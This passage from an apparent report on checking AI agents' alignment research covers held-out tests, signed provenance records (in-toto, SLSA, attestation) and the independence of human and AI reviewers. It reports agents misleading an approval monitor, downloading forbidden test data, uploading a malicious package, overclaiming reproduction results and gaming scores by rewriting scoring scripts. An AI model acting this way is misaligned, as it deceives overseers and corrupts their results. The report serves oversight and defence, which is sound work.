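The most important protection is a final test that the agents never receive scores from. How much it reveals depends on where the data come from:

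| How the method got its score | New questions from the same source | An entirely new dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A lucky run | The gain shrinks or disappears. | The gain shrinks or disappears. |
| Memorised or inferred test answers | The gain disappears. | The gain disappears. |
| A pattern in the data that gives away the answer | The gain usually remains. | The gain disappears if the new data lack the pattern. |
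| A forbidden way of finding the answer, such as running the code | The gain remains. | The gain disappears if that route is closed. |
| An honest method that suits one kind of data | The gain remains. | The gain may shrink or disappear. |

A harder set of questions is not necessarily a new dataset in this sense. Wen and colleagues' tests included a portion deliberately unlike the training data, with competition problems for mathematics and more difficult tasks for coding. Methods that exploited patterns in the training data still scored well on this portion because it contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues recommend using several datasets during the search and entirely different ones for the final test.

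For the invented experiment, 1,000 new questions in the same format would show whether the 78% was luck. But if the user still favoured answer (A) every time, they would not reveal that a model had only learned to avoid (A). A conversation test with no lettered answers would reveal this, but a legitimate method that works only on multiple-choice questions could fail that test too. To tell the two apart, a reviewer could keep the multiple-choice format and vary which answer the user favours, because only the legitimate method would keep its gain.

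## What software supply-chain auditing adds

A final test is worth little if the agents submit the wrong model or if someone changes the score file afterwards. A reader of the finished report can't see either problem. Users of ordinary software are in the same position. A program may contain hundreds of parts written by strangers, and users can't watch the build platform, the system that turns source code into a finished program, put them together. In an attack discovered in 2020, intruders took over the build platform of the software company SolarWinds and added malicious code during each build. The company's programmers could not have found it by reviewing their source code.

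Software supply-chain auditing checks where a program's parts came from and what happened to them on the way to the user. Its tools mainly protect integrity, meaning that nobody has altered or swapped anything. Integrity does not guarantee correctness, meaning that the program does what it should. For example, if the scoring script in the invented sycophancy experiment miscounts, the 78% result is wrong even if every file reaches the reader unaltered.

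### Signatures, logs and lists of parts

To create a digital signature, the signer uses a private key to compute it from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this file. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) points out that it doesn't show that the file's contents are true or that they include every relevant fact.

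An attestation is a signed statement that a given step turned given inputs into a given output. For example, the evaluator could sign a statement that running a scoring script on a model and a set of questions produced a score file, identifying each of the four by its hash. The attestation is a small piece of a provenance graph that a named party vouches for.

A signature alone doesn't show when somebody signed, or whether the signer also signed a contradictory statement. A transparency log, which is an append-only log that outsiders can check, helps with both. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, and continues until one hash covers everything. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. Proving that one entry is among a million takes only about 20 hashes. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes logs in which independent witnesses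 also sign the final hash, which makes it hard for the log's operator to rewrite the log's history unnoticed.

Sigstore, a free signing service, combines signatures with such a log. Signers often lose or leak keys that they have to keep for years. With Sigstore, the signer instead logs in with an existing account, such as a GitHub account, and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that account for a few minutes. The signer signs the file, Sigstore records the signature in the log, and the signer discards the key. A verifier can later use the log to confirm that the file was signed during those few minutes.

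A bill of materials lists a program's components and usually their versions, so a team that learns a library is faulty can find every program that contains it.

A build is reproducible if repeating it with the same inputs gives a bit-for-bit identical file. Someone else can then check the result without trusting whoever produced it. Making a table from stored scores easily meets this standard, but training a model on GPUs often doesn't, because rounding can differ between runs. A mismatch after retraining therefore isn't proof of tampering.

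### An in-toto layout for the invented experiment

The framework in-toto checks that authorised parties carried out the right steps on the right files. According to in-toto's *Getting started*, the project's owner signs a layout, which lists the permitted steps, the keys that may be used to sign each one, and rules for the files. Whoever carries out a step runs it through in-toto's software, which hashes the input and output files and saves a signed record called a link. At the end, a verifier compares all the links with the layout.

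A simplified layout for the invented experiment might look like this, with in-toto's own rule names in capitals:

| Step | Who must sign | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Research lead | None | CREATE the original model, training examples, 200 questions and all scripts |
| Training | Computing platform | MATCH the original model, examples and training script from Data | CREATE the trained model |
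| Scoring | Evaluator | MATCH both models (from Data and Training), and the questions and scoring script from Data | CREATE the replies and scores |
| Table | Evaluator | MATCH the scores from Scoring and the table script from Data | CREATE the table |
| Report | Research agent | MATCH the table from Table | CREATE the report |

A MATCH rule requires a file to have the same hash as in the earlier step. Each list of rules should end with DISALLOW *, because in-toto otherwise accepts any file that no rule forbids. Each input also needs a REQUIRE rule, or a signer could leave it out of the record.

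The scripts are in the Data step because in-toto's rules match files between steps and have no place for a fixed hash. The Scoring step grades both models with the same script, so the 70% and the 78% could no longer come from different versions. The verifier would catch most substitutions, but several serious errors would pass:

| What goes wrong | Result of the final check |
|---|---|
| An agent submits another run's model for scoring. | Fails, because the hash differs from the one in the Training link |
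| An agent rewrites the scoring script after the Data step. | Fails, because the script's hash has changed |
| Someone changes 78 to 80 in the score file. | Fails, because the Table step's input no longer matches |
| An agent trains the model elsewhere and signs the link itself. | Fails, because the layout doesn't accept its key |
| The original scoring script has a bad rule. | Passes |
| The training script has its labels swapped. | Passes |
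| The agents repeat the whole chain 150 times and submit the best result. | Passes |
| The report gives the right score to the wrong method. | Passes |

A fully signed result can still be misleading if the scoring rule is bad. If the research lead approves a scoring script that drops unreadable replies, a model that learns to ramble instead of conceding will get a higher score. Every hash will match and every signature will be valid, but the model will be no more truthful than before.

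A layout can also include inspections, which are commands that the verifier runs during the final check. One inspection could recreate the table from the scores, and another could compare the report's numbers with the table. These would catch a mistyped number, but somebody would still have to judge whether the text draws the right conclusion.

The links can also be incomplete, because in-toto records only the files listed by whoever runs the step. If the scoring script loads a helper program that nobody listed, the helper can change without affecting any recorded hash. in-toto also records a listed file even if the command never opened it. The computing platform should compile the list, since an agent could easily forget a file.

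In-toto checks work against a layout, a list of steps defined in advance, so it is poorly suited to a search in which agents choose each step as they go. During the search, the platform can sign a record of each run without checking it against a layout. In-toto is better suited to the final confirmation, because a preregistered plan already specifies the method, the data and the scoring script.

### How far to trust the platform that signs

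A layout specifies whose signature counts, but not how well that party protects its key. The industry specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades this protection. The current version, 1.2, released in November 2025, added a second set of levels, for source code. According to SLSA (2025), further sets for build environments and dependencies are still in development.

| Level | Main requirement | Use in an agent-run experiment |
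|---|---|---|
| Build 1 | The platform records how it made the product. | Helps to find honest mix-ups, but an agent could change the record |
| Build 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the record. | Reveals changes made after the run |
| Build 3 | Runs can't affect each other, and the code they execute can't reach the signing key. | Makes it very hard for an agent's code to forge the record |
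| Source 1 | The team uses version control. | Identifies the exact code |
| Source 2 | The history is complete and permanent, with a record of each change. | Shows when the scoring script changed and under whose account |
| Source 3 | The system enforces the team's own rules. | Can block a change that hasn't passed the required tests |
| Source 4 | Two trusted people agree to each change. | Prevents one person or agent from changing the scoring script alone |

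Build Level 2 would be enough to catch many honest mistakes, such as submitting a model from the wrong run. Level 3 is safer when agents are trying to raise a score, because they write the code that the platform runs. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, a few agents tried to mislead the monitor that approved their proposals, so a team shouldn't assume that agents would leave a record alone if they could alter it.

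SLSA explicitly excludes code quality. A product's SLSA level also doesn't cover its dependencies, which each have their own level. The specification defines source as something that people wrote or reviewed, so code that an agent wrote and nobody read doesn't count as source.

### Models, datasets and packages from outside

The sycophancy experiment starts with a downloaded model, and other experiments start with public datasets. Publishers can sign models and datasets the same way they sign programs, which lets the team confirm that it has the published files. *Sentry* (2025), which presents a system for authenticating machine-learning files, describes a Google initiative that would apply Sigstore and SLSA to models. A valid signature doesn't rule out wrong answers in a dataset or a hidden backdoor in a model.

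In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signing a fuller set of claims about each model, including its data, code, software, settings, seeds and hardware. The claims identify the model by hash, because a name can later point to a different file. An automatic gate then admits the model, blocks it, or holds it for human review. Tan and colleagues have not yet tested the gate and acknowledge that scanning a model's files can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor.

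Their proposal puts the claims about a model's release into an AI bill of materials, which extends the usual list of software parts to models and datasets. For the invented experiment, it would list the original model, the training examples, the questions and every software library. If, for example, the publisher of the questions later announced that ten answers were wrong, every affected result would be easy to find.

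An experiment's libraries need to be pinned, which means naming one exact version of each, ideally with its hash, so that every installation gets the same file. Without pinning, the team could repeat the experiment a month later with a newer library that parses the model's replies differently. But pinning does not correct an agent's choice of the wrong package, so every installation would repeat that mistake.

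Coding models sometimes name packages that don't exist. Anyone can register such a name on a public registry and upload malicious code for the next person or agent that tries to install it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. In a 2024 study with the same questions, the average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the others.

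The five models had 104 invented package names in common, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. So far, few people seem to have exploited this. About 1% of the 2,282 invented names had been registered within six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The rate was no higher for names that Churilov had accidentally made public. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

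These figures come from a November 2026 revision, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The earlier method counted some correct code as wrong because a Python package and the module it provides can have different names.

Smaller open models do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), 38% to 48% of the packages named by the smaller models in three families did not exist, compared with 18% to 28% for the larger ones. Churilov excluded several kinds of false alarm, so the two studies may not be comparable. Neither set of figures measures the error rate of agents, which can look up a package or notice that an installation has failed.

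Checking that a package exists isn't enough. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) reports that half of the wrong package names suggested by small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI, the main Python registry. An agent that installed one would get no error. A research team can avoid most of this risk by letting agents install packages only from an approved internal collection.

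Agents can also publish bad packages. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one of its models had uploaded a malicious package to a public registry during a cybersecurity test.

### Attesting training runs and evaluations

Signing a record of a training run takes very little time. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman et al., 2026) presents a training platform that hashes each job's inputs and outputs, creates an AI bill of materials, and signs both the bill and an in-toto link. This took about 0.4 seconds per job, whether training lasted 13 seconds or almost four minutes. Even if hashing a four-gigabyte model took much longer, the delay would hardly matter in a half-hour run.

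The platform's main drawback is that it runs only a few approved types of training. Users can't supply their own scripts, because their code might interfere with the record. The agents in the sycophancy experiment write a new training program for each method, so they couldn't use it. The platform also can't detect poisoned or biased data in a valid dataset.

The platform's own software can also misreport what it ran. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) gives the example of a server that runs a different model from the one its operator names. The software can still produce a complete, correctly signed record, because the signature shows only which key signed the record. A configuration mistake could have the same effect.

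A trusted execution environment can narrow this gap. It is a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip hashes the software that starts there and signs the hash with a key that nobody can extract. Users then have to trust the chip's maker, but not whoever runs the machine.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used this protection for evaluations. A model's owner and an auditor each send encrypted files to the protected environment, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to the result. Neither has to show its files to the other. The researchers ran three benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts for each benchmark. Their cloud service's protected environment had no GPU, so they used ordinary processors and a compressed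 version of the model:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Protected processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of ordinary processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| GPU without protection | $0.12 | 202 |

At these rates, generating 200 replies of 500 tokens each would take about 15 hours with protection and eight minutes on the GPU. According to the paper's introduction, the protected system costs 21.7 times as much as a GPU, but in the paper's table that is the ratio for the ordinary processor, and the ratio for the protected one is about 48. Signing the results would not have prevented this error, because both prices are correct.

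Newer hardware has removed most of the overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that protection increased response times on a single GPU by about 21% for one model and 27% to 30% for another. In *EnclaveX* (2026), checking a protected processor and GPU together took about 1.2 seconds. It would therefore be practical for a team to attest the final test of a small model.

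Large training runs are harder to audit. *Atlas* (2025), a system that records training and other steps in protected hardware, leaves training across several protected machines to future work. This limit wouldn't affect the invented experiment, since each run needs only one chip.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need to trust the hardware. It lets someone verify a computation without seeing the private data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes using these proofs to show which data batches and updates went into a model. But Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower even for running a model, which takes far less computation than training one.

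Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a signed statement about each commit (a saved set of changes) of agent-written code. It would link the commit to the sessions in which agents worked on it and name the models, the tools and the person responsible. If an agent rewrote the scoring script, a reviewer could use the statement to find the conversation that led to the change. The statement doesn't have to name a reviewer, but a team could block any commit without a named reviewer. They describe the design but don't report any use of it, and they note that a signature reveals edits to the statement but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it.

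### When every signature is valid

Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained the limits of checking source code in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler turns source code into a working program. Thompson described one that secretly added a backdoor to the login program and added the same trick to any new version of itself. The source code of both programs could be clean. If everyone used this compiler, reproducible builds wouldn't help, because every builder would get the same compromised program.

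David Wheeler later showed that building the compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler can expose the trick. Alignment researchers can apply the same idea to honest mistakes. If every team reads model replies with the same faulty library, repeating an evaluation will give the same wrong score, and the attestations will still be valid. An independently written scoring program might not share the fault.

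A trusted person can also sign something harmful. In March 2024, the Microsoft engineer Andres Freund noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. A contributor known as Jia Tan had put it there after spending more than two years gaining the maintainer's trust. By then, Jia Tan had the authority to publish new versions, so the signatures on them were valid.

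Part of the backdoor was in the published release files but not in the public source code, so comparing the two could have alerted people to it. That comparison would not have been enough if Jia Tan had put everything in the source code. Freund found the backdoor because he noticed the program behaving oddly, not because he found an error in a record.

Carelessness creates the same problem as malice. A research lead may sign the layout without reading the scoring script, and the signature will look the same either way.

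### Who should hold the keys

If an agent signs the record of its own work, the signature shows that the record hasn't changed since the agent wrote it. The record may still be wrong because the agent misunderstood what it had done. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes the general problem with such records, which is that the party providing the evidence is also the party under suspicion.

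Figuera surveyed projects that issue signed receipts for agents' actions and found that the signer was usually the agent, the platform running it, or a program under the same operator's control. In Figuera's alternative, Sello, the service that receives an agent's request signs the receipt, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a transparency log. Neither the agent nor its operator can forge such a receipt without the service's key.

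In the invented experiment, the computing platform could issue a receipt for each training run and the evaluator one for each score. Together, these receipts would form a register of runs that the agents couldn't edit. The register would still miss any tests that the agents ran privately. Figuera also acknowledges that services could collude with the operator and currently have little reason to issue receipts. A research organisation can require receipts from its own services, but it controls those services, so outsiders would still have to trust the organisation.

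Signing keys should go to whoever can vouch for each fact. The research lead signs the layout, the computing platform signs the training record, and the evaluator signs the scores. The agent can have its own key for signing drafts and proposed code. Its signature would show which agent wrote them, and the layout would not accept that signature on anything else.

This works only if agents have their own accounts, and often they don't. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a project where language models wrote all the formal proof code. Of the project's 2,778 commits, 83% were under human accounts, and only 28% of all commits carried any sign of an agent. According to *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), some coding agents routinely use their user's login.

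At its highest level, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to approve each change, but this rule can fail when an agent shares its user's account. If the agent submits a new scoring script under that account and one colleague approves it, the record shows two people, although only one may have read the code. If the agent had its own account, the rule would require two human reviewers.

SLSA lets an organisation exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates dependencies, from this review, but only if no single party can influence the robot's identity or code. A research agent would probably not qualify, since one person can change what it does by giving it a new instruction.

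## Human and AI reviewers and how independent they are

A rule that requires two reviewers doesn't say what they have to do. One might read the report in ten minutes while the other spends a week repeating the experiment. People use the word "review" for both, and for two activities in between. In the invented sycophancy experiment, the four would turn up different errors:

| Activity | Errors a reviewer can find | Errors a reviewer tends to miss |
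|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Impossible numbers, such as 78.3% on 200 questions, and conclusions that go too far | A plausible score that no run produced, or that belongs to another run |
| Inspecting the code and records | Misattributed scores, swapped training labels, a rewritten scoring script, runs missing from the report | Work that nobody recorded, and flaws in a test that the reviewer also takes for granted |
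| Reproduction: running the same code on the same data | Invented scores, missing files, steps that nobody wrote down | Faulty code, which gives the same wrong score again |
| Replication: testing the claim with new data or newly written code | Lucky results, methods that suit only one dataset, faults in the original code | Faults in any part of the experiment that the reviewer reuses |

If a reviewer reused the rewritten scoring script, even a replication with 1,000 new questions wouldn't reveal that the script drops unreadable replies. A reviewer who wrote their own script would have to decide how to count such replies, and would probably notice that the rewritten script ignored them.

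A failed repeat doesn't prove that the original result was wrong. A reproduction can fail because a GPU rounds differently, and a replication can fail because the replicator made a mistake.

### What an audit agent finds in good records

An audit agent is an AI agent that examines the records of research done by other agents. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested how much an audit agent's success depends on those records. DiscoveryAgent is a research system, built mainly at Stanford, in which a lead agent sends requests to helper agents. After each request, the system saves a checkpoint with the agents' conversations and results, and stores the matching versions of the code and data. The usual audit agent can read all of this but can't change it. Another version can also run new analyses but must save them in a separate folder.

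In the first experiment, the researchers took 50 claims from DiscoveryAgent's report on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the research look better, for example by inflating numbers or removing caveats. An auditor running on GPT-5.6-Sol then labelled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. The researchers repeated this with five different selections of altered claims.

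They scored the auditor by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged claims that really were altered, and recall is the share of altered claims that the auditor flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The auditor's average F1 was 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's records and 0.268 with only the report. Of the 50 claims, 25 were altered. An auditor that flagged 25 claims, 24 of them altered, would have 96% precision and recall and an F1 of 0.96. An auditor that raised no false alarms would get the lower score by finding about four of the altered claims. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without records wasn't flagging indiscriminately. It failed to flag most of the altered claims because it had nothing to check them against.

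How the records were organised also mattered. Auditors did worse with the files of two other research systems, even when the files contained the evidence. One report had inflated a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed, because the obvious summary file pointed to another file for the true value. Another report had dropped a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data, and all three auditors missed the omission. Audits tend to catch faulty code more often than questionable design choices or omissions.

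Every altered claim in this experiment contradicted something in the records, so a thorough search could in principle find it. An auditor would find it much harder to catch a mistake that the research agent made unintentionally and recorded as correct. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't measure scientific correctness.

### People working with an audit agent

The same team then asked eight people to review a paper on predicting how mutations affect proteins. DiscoveryAgent had done the research, and the paper contained 36 planted errors. The researchers had discarded errors that were too obvious and those that nobody could reasonably find in the hour allowed. Four reviewers, chosen at random, received the paper and the code, and the other four also received the checkpoints and an audit agent.

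| | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |
| Different planted errors found per person, on average | 0.25 | 3.5 |

The difference is large, but each group had only four people, and the developers were testing their own system. They also barred the first group from using any AI tools, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from this audit agent and its records and how much any AI assistant would have provided. Even with the audit agent, the average reviewer found only about a tenth of the planted errors.

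The other 19 findings from the second group matched no planted error. Some may be real faults in the original research, and others may be false alarms that the reviewers accepted. But at least one reviewer challenged the audit agent's report of a numerical error by pointing to a figure that supported the number, and the agent withdrew its claim.

The audit agent also found a real violation in the protein project. The research agent had instructions not to obtain the test data, but the audit agent traced some stored predictions back to a download of that data and identified the round of research in which it happened. The team restored the checkpoint from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, restricted file access and resumed the project at round 6. Later audits found no further access to the test data. Without the checkpoints, the team would probably have had to start the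 project over.

Some errors are easy to spot in the records only if the reviewer knows the subject. In a genetics project, DiscoveryAgent had to identify paralogs, which are genes descended from a duplicated ancestor. It grouped genes whose names began with the same letters, so it treated all genes starting with "CD" as relatives. The code did what the agent intended, but the grouping made no biological sense and undermined that round's conclusion.

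### Agents that repeat experiments

Reproducing a paper takes a person far longer than reading it, so it is an obvious job for agents. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that recent models have effectively saturated CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents rerun released code that is known to work. Its own, harder test uses 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. For each paper, it fixed in advance one result to reproduce, how close the agent had to get, and how much computing time the agent could use. Each of four agents tried every paper once.

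| What the original researchers had released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data, but no trained model | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The last row is replication as defined here, because the agent had to write its own implementation. The agent's most common mistake at this level was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. As a loose comparison, Salunkhe and colleagues cite a human researcher who had reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the original code.

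They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so these rates probably understate what the best agents can do. But frontier agents also struggle with full reproductions in other sciences. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten frontier agent set-ups 93 tasks from 12 research areas. The best set-up fully reproduced 14% of the tasks, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any of the ten. The agents often built plausible models and ran the simulations, but were weakest at validating the results.

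The agents' own verdicts were unreliable too. In *RECLAIM*, they claimed 128 successes, but an AI auditor that traced each number to the run that produced it confirmed 73. One agent claimed 43 successes when the auditor counted 10, while another claimed 19 when the auditor counted 27. Three people graded the runs without seeing the auditor's scores, and the auditor's verdicts on which results the agents had reproduced matched theirs with an F1 of 0.82.

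An agent's failure to repeat a result is weak evidence against that result. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran the right experiment but got a number outside the permitted range. Salunkhe and colleagues had no human reproductions to compare with the agent's, so they couldn't tell whether the agent had made a mistake, the random seed or hardware had shifted the result, or the paper was wrong.

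Independent teams can also disagree about the same paper. In 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a 19-day event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test papers from ICML, another large machine-learning conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, they examined 2,226 papers. Automated judging counted 266 as fully reproduced and found conflicting results from different teams for 242.

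A participant explained one such conflict in a comment on Hugging Face. One team tested a claim at the end of a parameter's range and reported that it failed, while the other tested values further inside the range and reported that it held. Both could be right about what they tested, so a reviewer's verdict is of little use without the conditions under which the claim was tested.

An alignment team checking its own agents has some advantages over these reviewers. It can keep every file, it controls the hardware, and in the sycophancy experiment a training run takes half an hour.

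### When two reviewers miss the same errors

If one reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, a second reviewer may catch many of them. How many depends on whether the two are independent, meaning that when one misses an error, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it. If both miss a share *m* of errors and their misses have a correlation of *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*).

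With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0, this is 4%. With *r* = 0.5, it is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%, three times as much. With *r* = 1, the second reviewer catches none of the errors the first missed, and 20% of the errors remain.

Reviewers who never speak to each other can still tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are hard for everyone. Suppose there are 80 easy errors, of which each reviewer misses 10%, and 20 hard ones, of which each misses 60%. Each reviewer misses 20 of the 100 errors, and both miss eight, compared with four if their misses were fully independent. Adding a third reviewer of the same kind would leave about four errors, whereas three fully independent reviewers would leave fewer than one. Giving the next reviewer a different job may therefore help more. For example, repeating the experiment might make an error obvious that is hard to see in the code.

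*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the overlap between the errors that AI reviewers find. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 samples (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), and Song's set-up planted five errors in each. A new Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Of these, 35 were the same errors, so neither reviewer found the remaining 65. Independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. The correlation between Claude's and GPT-5.4's misses works out at about 0.3.

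Claude and GPT-5.4 together still found more errors than two Claude sessions did (85 against 64), but this may be because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer. On the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and the mixed pair found 82, a difference within the noise. Asking Claude to review its work a second time in the same conversation gave the worst results of all ten set-ups.

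Detection also depended on the type of error. When GPT-5.4 also had the original instructions, it caught 58% of the factual errors but only 21% of the missing functions. Different models can therefore share a tendency to miss omissions. One person ran this small study, using Korean texts and models that are now old, and nobody checked by hand whether the program had matched the reviewers' findings to the right errors.

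Better models may not be more independent. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 language models in which the larger and more accurate ones had more strongly correlated errors. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### Two AI judges on 30 papers

AI judges also disagree about how strict to be. Alfaqeeh and colleagues took 30 of the agent-written papers from *Into the Unknown* and had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat the integrity check that GPT-6-Astra had made, with the same instructions and questions. Claude passed 12 papers and GPT-6-Astra passed six:

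| | GPT-6-Astra passed | GPT-6-Astra failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 passed | 5 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 failed | 1 | 17 |

The judges agreed on 22 papers, only about five more than the 17 expected if they had passed 12 and six papers at random. Yet each judge gave nearly the same answers when it graded a paper again. The benchmark asks one judge every question four times, which therefore reduces random variation but can't show whether another judge would have a different standard.

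A judge might also favour models from its own developer. Claude marked fewer integrity questions as failed than GPT-6-Astra did for every group of agents, and the gap was widest for Anthropic's agents (8.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for OpenAI's and 3.8 for open models). With so few papers, the differences between groups could be due to chance. The same pattern would appear if GPT-6-Astra were too harsh on Anthropic's agents. The two judges ran in different software, and nobody has checked which one agrees more with a human expert on the questions where they disagreed.

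Other research makes the suspicion reasonable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite work showing that language models can recognise their own writing and prefer it. The choice of judge can matter even more than it did here. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a study of an automated research system in which the share of its papers rated comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them.

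A team can't fully remove these dependencies, but it can avoid adding to them. The second reviewer should run on a model from another developer, work from the original files instead of the first reviewer's summary, and give a verdict before seeing the first verdict. In the sycophancy experiment, where Claude agents did the research, a Claude auditor and a GPT auditor would be a better pair than two Claude auditors.

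### Trusting an automated review too much

A person who checks an AI reviewer's work adds a second opinion only if they look at the evidence themselves. Suppose the AI and the person would each miss 20% of errors working alone. If the person accepts the work whenever the AI finds no errors, 20% of errors remain, compared with 4% if the two reviewed independently.

With some current systems, it would be a mistake to trust an AI reviewer that reports no problems. In *MLReplicate* (2026), an automated reviewer accepted 10 of 37 papers written by research agents, but human reviewers found invented results and flawed methods in the work of every system tested. In another study that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, agent-written papers received an average score of 6.1 out of 10 from AI reviewers and 3.8 from people.

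Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to older research on automation, which found that people rely too much on systems that seem competent and then abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. A research supervisor might accept a false result because an audit agent approved it, or stop using a helpful audit agent after one false alarm. None of the studies described here measured how often researchers accept an audit agent's wrong verdict, so the size of the problem in this setting is unknown.

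A human reviewer may have a language model do the review. ICML requires some authors to review other papers in return for submitting their own. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that 398 of these reviewers broke the conference's rules on using language models. The organisers rejected 497 papers connected to them, about 2% of all submissions. A team that pairs a human reviewer with an AI one may therefore get two AI reviews, possibly from the same model.

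One precaution is to require the audit agent to cite the file and line behind each finding, so that a person can look them up. The agent should also do this for claims it approves, because "no problems found" alone gives the person nothing to check.

### How to spend scarce human time

People can't inspect everything that agents produce. If a supervisor checked a random 20 of Arcadia Impact's roughly 200 submissions and found them all sound, up to 26 of the 200 could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. Random checks are also likely to miss rare errors. If only two of the 200 were faulty, a random sample of 20 would have a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

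An AI auditor can read all 200 submissions and flag the ones people should read first. But if people read only the flagged submissions, they will never learn what the auditor misses. They should therefore save time to read a random sample of the submissions it approved, and choose that sample after the agents have finished.

Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* describes a different way to decide what people review. An automated leaderboard ranked the participants' work, and the organisers read the records of the likely winners before confirming the prizes. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, the organisers also checked every claim that a paper's result was false. This puts human effort where a mistake would do the most damage, but people may never review good work that the automated judge ranked too low.

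A team can estimate how much a reviewer misses by planting known errors in a copy of the files and having somebody outside the review keep the list. If the reviewer finds 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If the team gives the same copy to two reviewers, it can also see how often they miss the same errors.

Without planted errors, a team might try to estimate the total number of errors from the overlap between two reviewers, as biologists estimate animal populations by catching, marking and recatching animals. The team would multiply the numbers of errors each reviewer found and divide by the number both found. Song's reviewers found 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, which gives an estimate of 56 × 64 ÷ 35 ≈ 102. Together they had found 85, so the team would think about 17 remained, when the real number was 65.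 The method assumes that the reviewers are independent, and it underestimates the remaining errors when they tend to miss the same ones.

A reviewer who finds planted errors such as altered numbers may still overlook a badly designed test. The team can make the exercise more realistic by planting copies of mistakes from its earlier projects, including omissions and poor design choices.

Human review is usually most valuable when it covers something that many results depend on. In the invented experiment, an error in the scoring script would affect all 150 runs, while an error in one training program would affect only the runs that used it. A person should read the scoring script, look at the replies whose verdicts changed when the agent rewrote it, and decide whether the questions measure sycophancy.

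## From sound experiments to a judgement that a model is safe

Suppose the agents in the invented sycophancy experiment had kept all 150 runs, left the scoring script alone, and confirmed the gain from 70% to 78% with new models and unused questions. A reader could then believe the 78%. But a developer deciding whether to release the model needs to know whether it is safe, and the score covers only a small part of that. A model that stands firm on science questions might still flatter a user who asks for medical advice, or deceive its developers about something else.

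Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that research by agents could lead developers to trust a dangerous model even if no agent is trying to mislead them. Their argument has four premises: researchers can measure alignment only indirectly, people systematically misjudge the indirect measures, agents' errors will be harder to spot than human ones, and developers can't safely learn from failure.

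### The overall safety assessment

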